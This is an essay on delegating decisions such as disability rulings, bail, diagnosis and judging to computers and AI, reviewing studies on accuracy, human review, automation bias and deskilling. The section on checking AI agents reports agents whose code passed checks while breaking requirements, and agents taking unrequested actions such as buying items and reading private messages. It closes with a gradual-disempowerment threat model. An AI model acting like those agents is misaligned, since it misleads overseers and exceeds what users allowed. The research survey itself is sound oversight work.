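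William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly even. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview. Formulas probably do better partly because they weigh the same facts the same way every time, while a person's weighting changes with tiredness and the previous case. But people chose the facts that went into the formulas, and the studies covered only questions whose outcomes somebody could later check.

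### The defendants whom judges jailed

Sometimes a decision prevents us from seeing the outcome we would need to judge it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decided whether a defendant went home before trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that he would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the charge, the defendant's age and his criminal record.

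Suppose the program would release a man whom the judge jailed. Nobody can observe whether he would have come back to court. His file may look just like those of released men who did, but the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in it.

Kleinberg and colleagues used two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely determines which cases each judge gets. In this invented example, a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants.

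| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 200 | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Lenient judge, then the program jails 100 more | 200 | 800 | 80 |

The program picks its 100 from the people the lenient judge released, so the researchers know what each of them did. It ends up jailing as many people as the strict judge, with 24 fewer missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data.

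The comparison works only for a program that jails more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these people would behave much like released defendants with similar records, and then test how much the results depended on that assumption. They estimated that the program could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites the study as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. The study is good evidence that the program predicts better, but it doesn't settle how many missed court dates would justify jailing one more person, which is the same kind of choice as setting the threshold of a fraud score.

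Similarly, if the benefits office pays the injured worker, nobody learns whether she could have managed lighter work. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) compared American disability applicants assigned to lenient and strict examiners. For about 23% of applicants, the result depended on which examiner they got, and benefits reduced employment in this group by 28 percentage points. So an office can partly check its rulings, though someone may find a job that it was unreasonable to expect her to do.

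### Diagnosis

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google found that a language model called AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than doctors, whose judgement was once a standard example of what computers lacked. Actors played patients in 159 scripted cases. They consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Consulting by text helped AMIE, since most doctors are not used to diagnosing people they can't see or hear.

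In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first posted in 2024, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors, using real patients' records from a Boston emergency department. With only the information available when a patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while the two doctors did so in roughly half. The doctors who marked the answers did not know which came from the model.

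A computer's result can look better than it is when the people it is compared with are at a disadvantage. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system solved at least 80% of a set of famously hard cases, compared with 20% for 21 doctors. But the doctors were generalists, and the rules barred them from looking anything up. That system is already old, and current models are unlikely to do worse. There is now strong evidence that language models can match doctors at naming a disease from a written record. The evidence is weaker for the rest of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient is afraid to mention something.

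### Research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing experiments, which scientists often describe as a matter of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and gave them to models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone, so coding skill made no difference.

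Efficiency here means how little computing time it took to reach a given score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. With only eight problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

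Each problem came with a clear score that the researcher could check quickly, which is rare in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn retested two older Claude models on four of the problems with the scoring method hidden. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts always had the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

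In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the submissions they classified, whether from models or experts. TasteVal did not test the ability to decide which problems are worth working on, which may be the hardest part of taste.

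### Why an average can mislead

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the five averaged 86%.

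Some drop is inevitable. If a model gets 97% of answers right and its mistakes fall at random, it will get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking again can catch random slips, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

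These results don't show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but all four people who tried a question got it right in only 86 of 136 cases. No individual answered the same question four times. The comparison also favours people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and at least three of the four people had got right.

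The test does show that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model either missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise. Meehl's broken-leg example involves the same kind of error. A computer might rule correctly on 97 of every 100 disability claims and fail mostly on claims that look ordinary except for one unusual fact. An office that knew only this overall accuracy rate would not know which claims to send to a caseworker.

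### When judges and computers disagree about the law

In medicine and bail, researchers can usually say afterwards what the right answer was. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) studied a case where they could not. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling fitted precedent. The judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Instructing GPT-4o to act more like a human judge did not change this.

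Posner and colleagues later tested newer models on a dispute about which state's law applies to a car accident. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges ruled inconsistently and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. But the study counted departures from the law as errors. By that standard, the northern juries who refused to convict people for helping others escape slavery also erred. Some legal rules also give judges discretion, so a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the rule as intended.

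Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge. In his lecture on the experiments, Posner pointed out that the models resemble students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison proves little, since law students are unqualified to be judges for reasons other than their respect for precedent. The defendant's likeability had no bearing on the legal question in the war crimes case, so an unlikeable defendant would be right to prefer GPT-4o.

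A larger study better supports Posner's doubts. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople, lawyers and judges, using about 50,000 decisions on cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice. People weighed the two against each other, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons made little difference. On this evidence, they were hardly exercising judgement, even when they reached a defensible result. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be better at weighing law against justice, but the newer models in the car accident test showed no sign of improvement.

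### Agreement with people as a test

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers often compare the computer with people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by models from three companies with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper suggests that the models may be more accurate than judges when properly prompted.

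A program can be closer to the judges' average than the judges typically are and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always gives 8 years differs from it by only 2, so it does better than the judges on this test. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the program is wrong by 6 years and the judges by an average of 4. Any program that always gives the same answer will do well on this test unless that answer is far from the judges' average.

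Consistency has some value of its own, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free. But a system can be consistent and still be wrong. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time and eight of nine models did so every time. The benchmark measures how well models imitate people, so this consistency counts as a failure there, whereas Kelly and colleagues would count it as a success. A fairer test of competence would also change relevant facts, as the test for tracking does.

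It also matters which people a model agrees with. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 legal situations, such as how many days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. The models' answers were mostly within the human range, but they varied less, tended to favour governments and corporations, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. If they hold up, a claimant who appealed from one model to another might face the same bias twice, while two caseworkers would be more likely to differ.

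### Judging the reasons

Moor proposed examining the reasons for a decision when the standards for judging it are fuzzy. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) did this in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* with 16 American contract law professors. The professors wrote answers to typical student questions, then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred a language model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and nearly as often on hypothetical cases as on questions of fact. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'.

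Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of the models' lead. The professors also agreed with one another more than they would have if each had judged by personal taste. These results are good evidence that models can meet a profession's standard for explaining the law. They are much weaker evidence that models can decide cases well, because two opposing answers can both be excellent, as Salinas and colleagues note, and a judge has to choose one.

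Danica Dillion and colleagues ran a similar comparison for moral advice in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). They asked 900 Americans to rate answers to 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. These ratings measure only perceived quality. Readers may not be able to reliably tell good moral advice from bad, and they may rate smooth, careful prose highly whether or not the advice is sound. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that people will find a machine's moral reasoning hollow.

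Some scholars argue that no test of this kind could be enough. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises an argument that judging can't be reduced to computation when the values behind the law are in dispute. This happens when technology creates situations the law never anticipated, when the facts are settled but don't fall clearly on either side of a legal line, or when a case involves conflicting values that can't be measured on a common scale. Human judges face these difficulties too, and the lack of a computable answer isn't evidence that people find the right one. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) contains a related point that is harder to answer. Anyone who says that AI improves judging must already have an ideal of good judging, and the experiments can't provide one.

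### What would change people's minds

Evidence should affect Moor's view the most. If computers kept diagnosing better than doctors from records but did much worse with unusual patients, he would have to leave those patients to doctors. If computers did better with unusual patients too, he would have little reason to keep them from diagnosing, apart from the side effects on people.

People who want somebody to answer for each decision would learn little from knowing that a computer is more accurate. They should care more about whether its stated reasons predict what it does when the facts change. If those reasons don't, an official can't honestly use them to explain a refusal. Posner doubts that current models' stated reasons drive their decisions. For those who base limits on respect, the size of the difference in accuracy between computers and people matters, since even Susienka allows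 that a computer may sometimes be the best option overall.

Weizenbaum's permanent ban would apply whatever the test results. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue, for reasons close to his, that an answer matching a person's is no sign of judgement, because language models only continue text in statistically likely ways, without beliefs or experience of the world. But they also predict practical failures that researchers can test for, such as mistaking a threat for a neutral remark. If language models came to make such mistakes less often than people do, the argument would still describe a difference between people and machines, but it would no longer be a reason to expect worse decisions from machines.

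The benefits office could run its own test by giving the computer and several caseworkers the same old claims, including reworded copies and claims with one decisive fact changed, and comparing their rulings with the results of appeals. But the appeals would be an incomplete check, because some claimants were too ill or discouraged to appeal. The office wouldn't know whether it had been right to refuse them, just as Kleinberg and colleagues didn't know what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released.

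## Does a person who reviews a computer's decisions still decide?

Even if the benefits office's computer did well in such a test, the office would probably not let it decide alone. The usual compromise is human review, which some laws require. The computer proposes a decision and a person approves or rejects it. This offers something to almost everyone in the debate, but only if the person really decides. Moor gets the computer's competence, people who want someone to answer for each decision get a named official, and Susienka gets a person who can consider what a refusal will do to the claimant.

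A caseworker who approves a computer's refusal of an injured worker's claim may still be deciding in Moor's broad sense, even if she agrees with the computer all week, because a good computer gives her few reasons to disagree. It depends on what she would have done with a bad proposal. If she would have approved that too, the computer made the decision.

### What a reviewer needs

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that formally involving a person is not enough, and that the person also needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest what the system produces. The caseworker would need the worker's full medical reports, rather than the computer's summary, and enough time to read them. She would also need to know enough about injuries and jobs to say what lighter work the claimant could do, and be free to disagree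 with the computer without suffering for it. If she must write a page of reasons each time she rejects its recommendation and none when she approves it, while her manager counts the cases she closes, she has an incentive to agree.

In Poland, a computer once sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the results, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) reports that they questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The reasons it lists include lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

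In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on human review. Some forbid a computer to decide alone, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone press a button to approve each one. Green found that people mostly can't do what the other policies require. They accept bad advice, and when they override a computer, they often make the decision worse. He thinks such policies also do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and shift blame from the officials who chose a system to the front-line staff who review its output.

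### Automation bias

People who check a computer too little can miss problems that it fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events they needed to respond to. When the aid gave no alert, they responded correctly to only 59% of events, although their gauges showed what was happening. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

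People also follow wrong advice, and expertise only partly protects them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

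These figures may not apply in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong so often. But a more reliable tool would not necessarily reduce the bias, since people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently help. Both findings are worrying for the review of disability claims, which take much longer to check than a sum.

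Automation bias is not inevitable. Its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a language model prepared assessments before patients saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell the specialists' notes from notes written without the model, so the doctors do not seem to have copied it. But the notes would also look alike if the model's assessments had mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

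### People and computers together

Reviewers can also trust a computer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of that advantage.

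People working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. When they worked together, the person nearly always made the final decision. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Both figures are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

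How well people and computers did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, review works best when the computer is worse at the task than the reviewer, but an office has the least reason to use a computer in those cases.

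More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that this division was the cause.

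Whether human review looks like an improvement depends on what it replaces. If caseworkers have been deciding alone, giving them a computer's advice will probably improve their rulings. But if the computer already decides better than they do, having them check its work may make the rulings worse.

### A judge with and without a risk score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have just been arrested can sign for their release or must post cash bail. A formula recommends one or the other based on their age and criminal history. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

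As in the New York bail study, some outcomes were missing. But the cases were divided at random, so each group should contain about the same proportion of people who would commit a crime if released on a signature. If fewer people released on a signature offended in one group, the judge must have required cash from more of the would-be offenders in that group. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups without knowing the total number in either.

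In interim data from 1,891 cases, the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation about 30% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 25% of the time when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would not have offended. A language model alone also did worse. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that computer advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

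The judge was still deciding. The trial gives Dane County good reason to keep it that way, but much less reason to keep using the formula. A better program might produce a different result, since Kleinberg's program predicted better than New York's judges.

### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent's mistakes can be hard to spot because they look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

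Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or they may have taken longer because they had a fault to fix. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the study, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed. This improvement suggests that reviewers should learn the results of their reviews, though practice may explain some of it.

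People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of these seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Others first wrote rules for the agent. They mostly told it to ask them before acting, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. Participants reported feeling highly in control whichever method they used.

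Some of these approvals were probably real decisions, since a traveller may be glad of a lounge pass she didn't request. But about a third of the people who approved every action let the agent read private messages, which is harder to explain. A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

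### Reviewing 400 cases in a day

In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) reports Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule". Suppose a caseworker reviews 400 of the computer's proposed rulings in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Suppose also that the computer gets 2% of them wrong, or 8 rulings, and that she catches 30% of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the 392 correct rulings. On average, she would remove 2.4 errors and add 11.8, leaving about 17, compared with 8 without her review.

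The table shows the effect of changing one thing about this arrangement. In the last row, she reviews only the 40 rulings that claimants dispute, which include 6 of the 8 errors. She has 12 minutes for each ruling and catches 70% of those 6 errors.

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 17.4 |
| She wrongly overturns only 0.5% of correct rulings | 8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
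| The computer is wrong in 20% of cases | 80 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 |
| She reviews only the 40 disputed rulings | 8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

Let e be the computer's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct rulings that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if ce is greater than w(1 − e). When the computer is wrong in 2% of cases, c must be more than 49 times w. If she overturns 3% of correct rulings, she adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every one of the computer's. If she overturns 3% of correct rulings and catches 30% of the computer's errors, review reduces errors only when the computer is wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

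Reviewing only disputed rulings formally gives the computer more power, because its other rulings stand without anyone's approval. Yet it leaves the fewest errors of any arrangement with this computer, because the caseworker spends her time where the errors are. As with appeals, though, some wrongly refused claimants never dispute the ruling.

These totals also count all errors equally. If all 400 rulings are refusals, the caseworker reverses wrongful refusals but adds undeserved payments. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least five times as bad as an undeserved payment should prefer even the 72-second review to none.

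### Harmful overrides and empty approvals

The example supports Moor's point that overrides can do harm. Under the original arrangement, the caseworker overturns about 14 rulings a day, and roughly five in six of those changes are mistakes. If her manager notices and tells her to override less, she may well stop overriding altogether, which would bring the errors back down to 8. The office would then have delegated every ruling to the computer, but it could still tell claimants that a person decided. The injured worker would have less reason to ask how the computer works, and the caseworker's name would be on the refusal if it was wrong.

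One response is to hold the computer to a higher standard. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that, with few exceptions, people should not use decision tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human". This makes sense if reviewers can't be relied on to catch mistakes, but it also makes review less useful, since a reviewer who is worse than the computer is more likely to make its decisions worse.

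Even then, review can have benefits that an error count leaves out. A supplier may be more careful if it expects someone to examine its program's output, and a caseworker who has read the file can explain a refusal to the claimant. Reviewers may also stop rare disasters, especially if they have information that the computer lacks. The officers who doubted the missile warning from Thule knew that Khrushchev was in New York. A caseworker who misses subtle mistakes about lighter work might still notice that the computer has refused a claimant because it confused her with someone who died. But these benefits depend on the reviewer paying attention, which an office can check.

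The office could slip in proposals it knows are wrong and see whether she rejects them, much as airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. It could also use old claims with a known correct answer to measure how often she overturns good rulings. It would have to stop any planted ruling from reaching a real claimant. A precise estimate would also take a long time. If the office planted two errors a day for 20 days and she caught 12 of the 40, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

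The office could also withhold the computer's proposal in a random sample of cases, as the researchers did in Dane County. If the caseworker agreed with the computer just as often without seeing its proposals, her agreement would be her own judgement. If she agreed much more often after seeing them, and also approved most of the planted errors, the office should give her fewer cases and more time. If that didn't help, it should admit that the computer is deciding and judge the system on how well the computer does alone.

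## Does delegation weaken judgement, and can it be undone?

Giving a caseworker fewer claims and more time helps only if she still knows how to assess a claim. Critics of delegation fear that she will lose this skill once a computer assesses claims, and that trainees will never learn it. Researchers call both problems deskilling. Critics also fear that an office built around a computer could not go back to having people decide claims.

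### Doctors after AI arrives

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The centres used the program on some days but not others, and the study compared examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

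The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which looks like a benefit only when compared with their new, lower rate without it.

The study was observational, so the researchers did not control who got AI or when. All four centres introduced it within a few weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free time to see people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The detection rate also fell most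 at the two centres where it had been highest, perhaps because they had just had a few unusually good months.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. Doctors can start looking carefully again much more easily than they can relearn what to look for.

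*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
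|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start, though AI had helped them while they had it. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate. However, the Norwegian trial had no comparison group without AI, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of a centre that put AI in half its examination rooms, also found no decline in the rooms without AI between 2021 and 2023.

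Trained doctors therefore seem less likely to lose their skill for good than the Polish result suggested. But all three studies were of doctors who had learned to find growths before they had AI.

### People who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required learning a library of ready-made code none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the rest scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when reviewing a computer's work. The assistant did not save significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

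Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have chosen the better ones.

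Other experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some of 354 people had help from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning. On three further problems, they did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout, though some of that may have been annoyance at losing the help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) let some of 124 people buy hints while solving logic puzzles. Later, without hints, every group was about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none. Those who had worked longer on their own before asking for a hint improved more.

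AI can also teach. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Unrestricted AI help improved pupils' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that students in a Harvard physics course learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class with human teachers. A trainee caseworker would probably learn more by assessing a claim and then asking the computer what she had missed than by reading its ruling first.

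She might not notice if she were learning too little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI's help did not reliably play better on their own than people who had never had help, but they rated their own success more highly.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Drawing on Aristotle, she argued that people become morally wise partly by acquiring skills, such as noticing that someone is ashamed or sensing when a rule has become cruel. They learn these skills by practising in real situations and seeing what follows. If machines take over those situations, people get less practice, and fewer develop good moral judgement. Her examples include robots that take over fighting from soldiers and the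 care of relatives from families. She thought technology could also strengthen moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

If Vallor is right, the disability office loses something even when the computer's rulings are correct, because its future managers will never have had to decide what to ask of a person in pain. But practice can teach bad habits, and a caseworker who rushes through 400 claims a day may mostly be learning to be indifferent. People also exercise moral judgement at home and among friends, so losing one kind of practice at work need not ruin it.

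The experiments above measured polyp detection, quiz answers and puzzle solving, not moral judgement. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma swayed people's answers, but this does not show that people lost the ability to judge without it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there is almost no research on how repeatedly delegating to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves. Vallor's argument is plausible, because most skills need practice, but for now it is an inference from other skills.

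### When an institution cannot do without its computer

Weizenbaum argued that institutions, too, can lose the ability to decide. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is built into so many parts of an organisation that removing it would wreck the whole. He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing a computer may be irreversible. He also claimed that the computer "was not a prerequisite to the survival of modern society" after the Second World War, but that American government and business embraced it uncritically, and society then took a form that could not survive without it.

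The same could happen to the disability office. It installs a computer to help 60 caseworkers, and after a few years it employs only ten. The legislature, knowing that a computer will do the arithmetic, then creates a benefit that changes every week with the claimant's wages. The office now needs the computer, though it didn't need one to run the older, simpler benefit.

The office can depend on a computer and still control the computer's decisions. It also depends on electricity, but the power company has no say over who gets a benefit. The office could replace its program with a better one if it still employed people who could tell which was better. Deskilling therefore makes Weizenbaum's warning more serious, because an office that has lost its experienced caseworkers can neither take the decisions back nor judge a replacement.

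### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to whole societies. Their argument does not require any AI system to seize power or disobey its owner. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
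3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose much of that influence.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

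For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour. Workers spend their wages, so businesses make what workers want. If AI becomes better and cheaper than employees, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, and businesses have less reason to serve the people who used to earn them. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so skills can decline before AI can do the work.

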